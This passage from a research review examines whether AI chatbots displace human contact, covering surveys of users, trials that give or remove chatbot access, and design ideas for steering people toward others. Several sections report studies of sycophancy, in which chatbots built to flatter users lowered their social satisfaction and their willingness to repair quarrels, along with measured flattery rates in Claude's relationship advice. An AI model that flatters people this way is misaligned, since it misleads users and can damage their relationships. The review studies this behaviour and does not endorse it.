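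- Loneliness makes people use chatbots. He has nobody to ring, so he opens the app.
- Both are true. A lonely month leads to more chatting, which leads to a lonelier month.
- Something else causes both. Moving to a new city took him away from his friends and also gave him empty evenings. His loneliness and his chatbot use would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

Chatbots may also bring some people closer to others. Several of the users Siddals and Manoli interviewed said this had happened to them. A weak overall link could therefore hide opposite effects in different people.

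Even if chatbots make people lonelier, they may not do so by displacing human contact. The flattering chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made people less satisfied with their social lives, but not detectably less sociable. So to establish displacement, a study has to measure contact as well as loneliness.

A single survey can't distinguish between the four explanations, because all of them predict that heavy users will be lonelier when surveyed. Surveys repeated over months can show which change came first. But a man becoming depressed might start using a chatbot in March and stop seeing friends in June, and the chatbot would look like the cause. Random assignment addresses this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot.

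No study has all the features of an ideal trial, which would take chatbots away from a random half of a group of people who already rely on them, then record whom everyone in the group saw over the following year. The trial would also need to separate the effect of losing the chatbot from the effect of losing something to do on a screen.

### Surveys of people who already use chatbots

Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, surveyed 1,090 people in China and grouped them by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 who relied on it most for comfort and company scored 1.76 for the support they received in real life, compared with 3.58 for the 154 who got little support of any kind from AI. All four explanations fit that gap. The 378 also reported the least need for support, which would be surprising if they turned to AI because they lacked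 support elsewhere, so part of the gap may come from how people filled in the questionnaire. Wang-Sun and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in parallel. In the first, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of the conversations contained no sign of empathy, affection or support. OpenAI also looked at each day's thousand heaviest users of voice mode. Emotional exchanges made up a large part of the conversations for only a small group of them, who were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

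OpenAI notes that emotional use is concentrated among few users, so its effects may not show up in averages across the platform. If ChatGPT had replaced human friends for one user in a thousand, the average user's social life would look the same. The survey asked people how they felt about ChatGPT, so their answers can't show whether they had stopped seeing friends or family.

Emotional use is much more common on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters such as friends, partners and therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 of its adult users in the US, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to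 describe the relationship.

People with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided in chatbots more. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, on a measure that included loneliness, belonging and support from others. Yet people who used chatbots more intensively, for whatever purpose, reported higher well-being, which does not fit the idea that chatbots do harm simply by taking up time. This positive link disappeared when the researchers used the chat histories that participants had shared, while the link between companionship use and lower well-being remained.

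The gap in well-being was wider among companionship users who confided more. Users' existing distress may explain this, rather than any harm from confiding in a chatbot. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state will have low well-being whatever the chatbot does. Zhang and colleagues accept that people with lower well-being may be the ones who seek companionship and confide more. The pattern also did not appear when they identified companionship users by how people described their relationship with the chatbot instead of by their main stated reason for using it.

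Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a companion chatbot makes up for having few friends. If it did, the size of someone's personal network should matter less to the well-being of people who use chatbots for companionship, but it mattered just as much. This counts against the possibility, raised by Campos-Castillo and colleagues, that isolated people gain the most from a chatbot's company. It doesn't show that isolated people gain nothing, because a single survey can't show how they would be doing without the chatbot. The headline of *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an announcement by Stanford HAI, part of the researchers' own university, is stronger than the study's design supports, even with the word "may".

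A later study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing displacement because it included questions about time with people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for time with others, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was not statistically significant.

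This is the pattern one would expect if chatbots displace people. But the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use, so the link between the two comes from a single survey even though the study lasted a year. A man who stopped seeing friends in January and took up Character.AI in March would produce the same data. The link was also modest, with an increase of one standard deviation in chatbot use going with 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time in person. Only 37% of the participants came back for the second survey, largely because most of the original group had left the site that recruited them.

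The study gives firmer evidence that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were using them more for companionship, and confiding in them more, a year later. This held even after the researchers accounted for how much people had done both at the start. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. If displacement happens, it may build up too slowly for a trial of a few weeks to detect.

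### Which comes first

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) has better evidence on the order of events. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. At each survey, between 26% and 30% of them were using chatbots socially, for things like advice on life decisions or regular conversation, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

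Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that, which looks like a cycle. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

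The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots held up on both measures, and the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier held up on one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn says this is because social connection is a more stable trait, so a technology is less likely to change it within months. She may be right, but the result on the single question may also have been partly luck. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

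They also asked about major events such as moving home, breaking up or having a child, which could have caused both loneliness and chatbot use. According to Hedrih, none of these events led to more chatbot use later, though people felt less connected after a breakup. This makes the simplest form of the fourth explanation, in which a single event such as moving to a new city causes both, less likely. It doesn't rule out gradual changes, such as a worsening illness or a job that takes up more and more evenings. And since both measures concern how people feel, even a real cycle might work through something other than lost contact.

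Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips to explain how talking to one can make people feel better at first and worse later. Someone who is starving should eat the chips, she says, but shouldn't let them replace better food. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in a trial Dunn worked on, students' loneliness fell most when they talked to another student, and that talking to a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than writing in a journal. Users would therefore lose out if a chatbot replaced time with other people, but not if it replaced time spent journaling.

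### Trials that gave people a chatbot

In the second of the two studies that OpenAI summarises, run by the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). In a personal conversation, someone might ask for help reflecting on what they were grateful for, while a non-personal one might be about whether remote work makes companies more productive.

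Across all conditions, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence on it. The trial can't show that heavy use caused these differences, though this finding is the one most often taken as evidence that heavy use isolates people. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation, but each person decided how long to keep talking beyond the minimum. Lonely people may have talked for longer because they had more time or a stronger wish to talk.

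In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point to a second problem, that no group went without a chatbot. People may have socialised less that month because of the weather or their workload. The Association for Psychological Science also describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A decline this slow would hardly show within a month, but it is a reason not to blame chatbots for every drop in human contact since.

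MIT's randomised comparisons were between different kinds of chatbot use, so they don't show what would have happened if people had not used a chatbot. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than non-personal ones, but with less emotional dependence at moderate levels of use. The engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text.

Guingrich and Graziano's own trial had the missing comparison group. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 of them finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their friendships and social lives, or in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

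This is some reassurance that a few weeks of light use does no great harm. But with fewer than eighty people in each group, the trial would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. It also wasn't designed to detect whether chatbot use takes time away from other people. Both groups spent the same ten minutes typing, so any time lost from, say, phone calls would be the same for Replika and Wordle. And the participants don't seem to have liked Replika much. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% for the word games.

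One difference was that after one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish than the other group for someone to talk to, for support and for company (1.95 against 1.46 after the first week, on a five-point scale). By the end of the third week the groups were alike again. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, which would favour chatbots by suggesting that they make people want more human contact. But the questions didn't specify a person, so people who had just got used to chatting every day might have wanted more conversation with a chatbot.

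People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had a larger, mostly positive effect on their relationships with friends and family. But they scored no differently from other users on a separate scale of social health. They may have noticed an effect that the scale did not detect, or they may have given Replika too much credit because they were fond of it. Such fondness could also bias other surveys that ask users whether a chatbot has helped their friendships.

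Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study in which some people used chatbots for emotional and social conversations every day. They became more attached to the chatbot but also reported liking time with other people more as the weeks passed. Another study, described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, had a more positive result than either trial. Students who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, and less socially anxious. This is hard to reconcile with Guingrich and Graziano's result, unless Replika takes longer than three weeks to help or suits students better than other adults.

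### Two weeks without AI

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly study newcomers, who may not have made it part of their lives. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. Their trial, which ran from May to July 2026, included 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. Because both groups gave up AI for some time, people were less likely to drop out of one group or guess what answers the researchers hoped for.

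A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered five surveys over the two weeks, and on most of the other days they reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

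| Measure | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Perceived support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact, from the surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions, from the daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from the daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

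People randomly assigned to go without AI for two weeks became less lonely, saw more people and felt they had more support. The average increase in time spent socialising wasn't significant, but the gap between them and the people who kept access grew significantly over the two weeks, which would make sense if people needed a few days to change their habits. Because the assignment was random, the increase in contact is better evidence of displacement than anything in the surveys.

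The effect on loneliness is small, about 0.7 points on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale by the conversion that Masi and colleagues used. It is also smaller than the effect of 0.3 that the researchers chose their sample size to detect. When an estimated effect is smaller than the study was designed to detect and is barely statistically significant, the true effect is often even smaller.

Going without AI had no significant effect on people's mood or broader psychological well-being. This limits how much good the change can have done them. It also makes the findings on loneliness and contact slightly more believable, since people trying to please the researchers would probably have said they felt happier too.

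Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, and productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. So the trial is not mainly about people who had to confide in a friend instead of a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues think AI may have been replacing small requests for help. Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes, or thought through ideas with colleagues, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Small requests like these can lead to longer conversations about how people are doing.

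Only 7.7% of the written comments from the two-week group supported that explanation by mentioning turning to people for something they would have got from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general, 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. People may ask for help without noticing, or a small number of them may have changed a great deal. They also might have benefited just as much from two weeks without some other website. Zhao and colleagues note that people who gave up social media in earlier studies also did more offline. No group in this trial gave up anything except AI, so the trial can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

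At the follow-up two weeks later, when everyone was free to use AI again, the group that had gone without it for two weeks was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. That group reported using AI less than the others, but the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data showed no significant difference between groups in messages, sessions or time. If AI had been displacing contact and people went back to using it as before, the benefit should have faded. Perhaps two weeks was long enough to restart a few habits, such as lunch with a colleague, that then continued. Or perhaps people who had completed a difficult two weeks were inclined to say they had changed, which would cast doubt on their reports of AI use, loneliness and contact. The usage data varied too much from person to person to settle the question.

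There are other reasons for caution. All the participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Those who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those who complied for one day earned less than $6. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, so the people who remained in each group may have differed. Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this and got similar results. OpenAI helped fund payments to the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the findings were not favorable to its product.

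### If the displacement happens in ordinary questions

Designers usually apply bridging to conversations about loneliness and distress. A chatbot that followed this rule would ask the man about his sister at half past one in the morning. The next day, it would help him cook their father's fish stew, word a complaint to his landlord and choose a present for a colleague, without suggesting that he talk to anyone. The rule would cover only about 3% of the conversations in Zhao and colleagues' sample, and it would miss everyday requests like these even if they take the place of human contact.

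The people he doesn't ask may lose something too. In their follow-up study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI, friends and relatives also lose opportunities for support and shared experience. The man's sister might enjoy being the one who remembers how to make the stew. That would be a small way of being needed, which Brownlee thinks matters a great deal.

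A developer could extend the goal to ordinary questions. If a man asked for a fish recipe, the chatbot would give it and add that his sister might remember what their father put in it. That could be a lovely suggestion once, but if one came with every recipe, tax question and spreadsheet formula, people would soon switch to another chatbot. People often ask a chatbot because they don't want to bother anyone, and those they would otherwise bother may be grateful. The autonomy objection is also stronger here than in a conversation about loneliness, because the man hasn't mentioned his family.

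Changing what the product makes easy may be better than changing what the chatbot says. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants should support social interaction and collaboration, and don't recommend that people give up AI. For instance, an assistant could make it as easy to work on a plan with two colleagues as to work on it alone. The user would still get help with the task, without a reminder to phone anyone. Nobody has yet shown that this would bring back the contact that people gained in the trial.

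The trial also doesn't support the idea that comforting people at night is harmless and that the trouble lies with recipes and work. It blocked every use of AI at once, and most participants had used AI for social purposes at some point, so part of the effect could have come from those conversations. If the man talks to a chatbot about his father's illness instead of to his sister, that one conversation might also harm their relationship more than asking it for fifty recipes. To compare the two kinds of use, researchers would have to block only emotional conversations for some people and only practical ones for others.

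### Where the studies conflict

| Study | Design | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang-Sun and colleagues | One survey, 1,090 people in China | People who get different kinds of support from AI | Those who use it for comfort and company report the least support in real life |
| OpenAI, analysis of conversations | Nearly 40 million interactions and a user survey | Heavy users and others | Emotional use is rare and concentrated in a small group |
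| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | One survey, 1,131 Character.AI users | Companionship and other uses | Lower well-being with companionship, higher with more intensive use overall |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Two surveys a year apart, 439 people in both | More and less involvement with chatbots | More involvement goes with less time in person and lower well-being |
| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys over a year, more than 2,000 people | Earlier and later answers | Loneliness predicts use on both measures, and use predicts loneliness on one |
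| OpenAI and MIT, experiment | Randomised trial, 981 people, 28 days | Nine kinds of ChatGPT use | Slightly less loneliness and less socialising overall, with worse results for those who chose to use it longer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised trial, 155 people analysed, 21 days | Replika and word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| PsyPost, study of students | Follow-ups over five months | Replika and a comparison group | Less loneliness with Replika |
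| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised trial, 625 people, 14 days | Two weeks and one day without AI | Less loneliness and more contact after two weeks, no change in mood |

The two trials with a real comparison group conflict less than they seem to. Guingrich and Graziano detected no effect from giving people Replika, while Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they lost all their AI assistants. But the Replika trial was far from sensitive enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Using a new app for ten minutes a day is also a much smaller change than losing a tool that someone has relied on for months or years.

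The conflicting findings on how much people use chatbots are harder to explain. In the MIT experiment, spending more time with the chatbot was associated with more loneliness. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, but with lower well-being in the 2026 follow-up. The conflict may be partly due to the researchers' measure of intensity, which includes how far chatbots are part of people's routines and whether people are proud of using them, as well as time. Cheerful people may answer such questions more positively. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, but early adopters may differ from other people in other ways.

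A daily time limit is one of the easiest safeguards to build, and it should help if the harm comes from the time people spend with a chatbot. But if people gradually stop asking one another for things over a year or two, someone could stay under the limit every day and still lose touch with the people they used to ask.

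## Does chatbot support change whom people want to talk to?

People can spend as much time with friends as before and still get less out of it. The man in the new city might keep up his football and his lunches while talking to a chatbot most nights, so a count of his hours with people would show no displacement. But he may start to think of the chatbot first after a bad day, and to mind that his colleagues miss the point of stories it follows easily. He may also feel that explaining his father's illness to his sister would take too much effort, or that he has already talked it through.

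Some people with AI partners describe changes like these. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) draws on interviews with young adults. One woman says she now turns to her AI companion first for emotional support. She says talking to it "makes me less interested in talking to my boyfriend", though she doesn't see this as a big problem. Another participant says people are easier to judge once you can compare them to "a perfect system". Few chatbot users have an AI partner, so the experiments below are a better guide to how common such changes might be, because they recruited ordinary adults.

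### Five studies of a flattering chatbot

The flattering chatbot mentioned earlier comes from a set of five studies with 3,075 participants, all of which Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate them. They made three chatbots from the same model, GPT-4o, and gave them the same instructions on tone:

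- The flattering chatbot agreed with the user's views and supported them.
- The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking a side. Language models tend to agree with people even without instructions to do so, so a second step removed validating language from its replies.
- The challenging chatbot questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments.

The first study, described earlier, compared the support people want from an AI with the support they want from someone close to them. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem support, but not significantly higher on information. Flattery therefore gave people more of the kinds of support they mostly look for from friends and family.

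In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Compared with the other chatbot's users, those who talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough (by 0.26). The second result may matter more, because people who feel they have talked enough about a problem have less reason to call someone about it. But these were predictions, and a real conversation might have gone better than people expected.

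In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers included topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone and neglecting sleep because uncritical agreement on them could do harm. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one.

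| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |

Average satisfaction with social life, on the original seven-point scale, was 5.51 among people who used the flattering chatbot and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. This comparison doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied using neither chatbot. There was no detectable change in time spent with others. Zhang and colleagues found that people more involved with Character.AI spent less time with others, but the twelve conversations assigned in this study are a small part of anyone's month.

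Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot leads people to hold their friends to a higher standard. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the flattering chatbot, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. If people had begun to hold their friends to a higher standard, they would probably have felt less understood by them, but they reported no significant drop. Another possibility is that the advice was bad. The flattering chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user, and people were more inclined to act on it. If someone is told he is right to refuse a friend's request, and he refuses, his week with that friend may well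 be less pleasant even if they spend just as many hours together.

In the last study, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which. More than half (54.6%) wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Letting users pick a style is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

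### What agreement does to a quarrel

Chatbot support could affect a relationship more directly when the user has fallen out with someone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions ended up 1.04 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or try to repair things in some other way.

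The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones. Writing a letter in an experiment is very different from apologising in person, but it is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating is.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may have made people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering and neutral chatbots in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were just as able to take that person's perspective. This suggests that staying neutral may not be enough to help people make up, and that a support chatbot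 might sometimes have to tell users they were rather harsh.

The chatbot could probably say so kindly. In a separate experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the replies. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. If the man complains that his sister never rings, a chatbot can be gentle with him without agreeing that she is selfish.

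Chatbots are especially likely to flatter people in conversations about relationships. Anthropic used an automated classifier to check Claude's replies and found flattery in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users disputed Claude's answers more often when the subject was a relationship, and flattery was twice as common in conversations where they did so. Claude also has only one person's account of what happened. Anthropic then built training examples around these situations. In a test on conversations that had drawn flattery from earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole drop, but the tendency can evidently be reduced.

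### Choosing a person or an AI

The studies of flattery mostly compare one chatbot with another, but Shi and colleagues compared an AI with a human listener. In two experiments, they asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and about two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of that choice, and told them whether it was an AI or a human. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. The main analysis covered 944 people.

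People clearly preferred the AI's support only if they had chosen an AI. In that group, those who got an AI were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human, and found their partner more empathic. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied, but they did not find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable to talk to. The AI's replies scored equally on an automated rating of empathy in both groups, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. This weakens the second view a little. If the man opens the app only because his sister is asleep, he may get less from it than someone who prefers a chatbot.

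Afterwards, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning that people tend to return to the kind of partner they had last.

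Most of that 25-point gap came from people who talked to a human and then became more inclined to talk to one. In that group, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among people who talked to the AI, about 68% had wanted one beforehand, and that share barely changed. Some people change their answers for no particular reason, which would pull both groups toward an even split, so the AI may have attracted people somewhat more than these figures suggest.

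The human listeners' main advantage seems to have been that they were less judgemental than people had feared, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Expecting judgement was one of the strongest predictors of choosing an AI, so a short, safe conversation with a person might correct the belief that keeps some users away from people. However, people who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for. The listeners were also strangers who had been told to be kind, so a conversation with someone like the man's sister may go differently.

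### What a month of personal conversations did

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day ChatGPT experiment by OpenAI and MIT, which randomly assigned whether participants' daily conversations were personal. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one answer.

| Daily conversations | Would choose a chatbot, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 → day 28 |
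|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who had personal conversations became more willing to choose a chatbot and less willing to choose a person, while those who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed. Both differences were statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than the five-minute chats provide, because the shift lasted beyond a single conversation and "a person" could mean a friend or relative. Still, more than seven in ten of the personal group would have chosen a human at the end. The analysis also covers only about half of those who completed the first survey, and people who kept up the daily chats may have been the ones who enjoyed them.

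Chatbot replies that validated feelings or expressed empathy were associated with a stronger shift toward AI, as were replies that offered support resources. Offering resources seems unlikely to put people off human help, so the replies may not have caused the shift. People with more troubles probably received more of every kind of supportive reply. The experiment randomly assigned only the topic of conversation, so it tested the effect of the topic but not of the replies.

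A larger trial also found that the topic matters, and that people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship, by joking, simulating emotions and talking about themselves, and to make others formal and distant.

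At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Those versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and the difference widened over the month. People who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, for example by wanting to take problems to it between sessions. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. Unlike participants in the three-week flattery study, people felt less understood over time, so the attraction of being understood may not keep growing.

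Talking to a chatbot for even five days may affect how comfortable people are asking others for advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked daily about relationships with one of three chatbots. People became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their chatbot knew nothing about them or if it remembered their earlier conversations. Comfort did not fall in the same way among people whose chatbot had a profile of them from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile seems more like a machine and so is harder to use in place of a person, but this is a guess. Every group talked to an AI, so the fall might have come partly from thinking about difficult relationships all week.

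### Why ordinary replies may matter as much as suggestions

Designers who favour bridging tend to concentrate on the reply in which the chatbot suggests contacting someone. These experiments give them a reason to look at its other replies too. Suppose the man spends half an hour complaining about his sister, and the chatbot agrees each time that she has let him down. If it then suggests ringing her, it has already given him several reasons not to. A chatbot that asked what her last few months had been like might make a call more likely, even if it never suggested one.

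Removing flattery would not eliminate the whole effect. In the 28-day experiment, personal conversations with ordinary ChatGPT were enough to shift people's preferences. In the three-week study, feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of the flattering version's advantage as a source of advice. But feeling understood is also much of what makes a conversation comforting, and people who hold the second view would not want a chatbot to stop providing it. Designers can remove empty agreement with little harm to users, but making users feel less understood would make the support worse.

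The effects are also small. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen user of the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied with their social life than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true, though here too an average could hide a few people who lose touch with their friends. The researchers looked for especially susceptible people and found that the effects were not concentrated among those with weaker social ties. It is also unclear whether the effects build up in any one person, since the greater inclination to ask the flattering chatbot for advice appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted.

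A more serious weakness is that almost all of this evidence is what people said they felt or would do. Someone who picks "chatbot" on a survey after using one every day for a month may only mean that it has become a realistic option, and may still talk to family. None of these experiments tracked whom people actually turned to when something went wrong. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks included questions about contact with others, but it didn't compare different styles of chatbot reply.

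A developer doesn't need to be sure of a large effect to make the easier changes, such as having the chatbot ask about the other person's side of a quarrel. Keeping users may be harder, since most people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them.

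## Does steering people toward others work?

A chatbot that never flatters the man may still fail to get him to ring his sister. For a suggestion to strengthen their relationship, he has to act on it, she has to respond, and they have to keep in touch afterwards. Few studies have followed people through all these steps. In most of the larger trials, researchers, trained facilitators or simple apps did the steering rather than a chatbot, so a designer who copies their methods can't assume that a chatbot would get the same results.

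### Giving someone a person to text

The surest way to bring about human contact is to give someone a person to talk to. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia did this in the student trial mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot eased bad moods but not loneliness. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes the preregistered study of 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, some students texted another first-year student, picked at random. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had told to listen, show empathy and behave like a supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

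Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who texted Sam, the chatbot, and among those who kept a journal. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was human or not, so the larger drop among those who texted a peer wasn't just due to more conversation.

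In the fifteen-minute experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a stranger and a chatbot eased loneliness about equally. The two findings are compatible, since one chat may feel much the same with either, but after two weeks of chats a stranger can become an acquaintance. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few of the students paired with Sam kept chatting with it.

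The chatbot, Sam, did worse than the human partners even though it expressed more empathy. UBC Psychology reports that students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects that Sam's users lacked the chance to care for someone, which is close to Brownlee's argument that people need to be needed. The trial didn't test this directly, though, and a fellow student has other advantages. Petrova points out, for example, that a classmate can invite you to a study group.

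The students were not typical of people who tell a chatbot they have nobody. Most were not very lonely at the start, and they lived among hundreds of others who were also looking for friends. Each pair had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have made it easier for them to trust each other. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults.

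The arrangement probably helped too. The researchers told both students to write every day, so neither had to wonder whether a message would be welcome. The man's sister has had no such instruction. To copy this trial, a service would have to find a willing partner and get both people to agree to a routine, which is much more than suggesting that someone send a text.

### Drawing a map of the people in someone's life

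The PALS trial tested a lighter kind of help, in which people reviewed their existing relationships and then chose groups to join. Band, Ellis and colleagues (2026, *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*) recruited 469 adults in England through 44 community organisations that considered them at risk of loneliness or isolation. Half were 65 or older, about half lived alone, and more than half had a household income below £15,600 a year.

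A trained facilitator took each person in the intervention group through an online tool:

1. The person named the people, places and things that mattered in their daily life. A pet or an online group could count.
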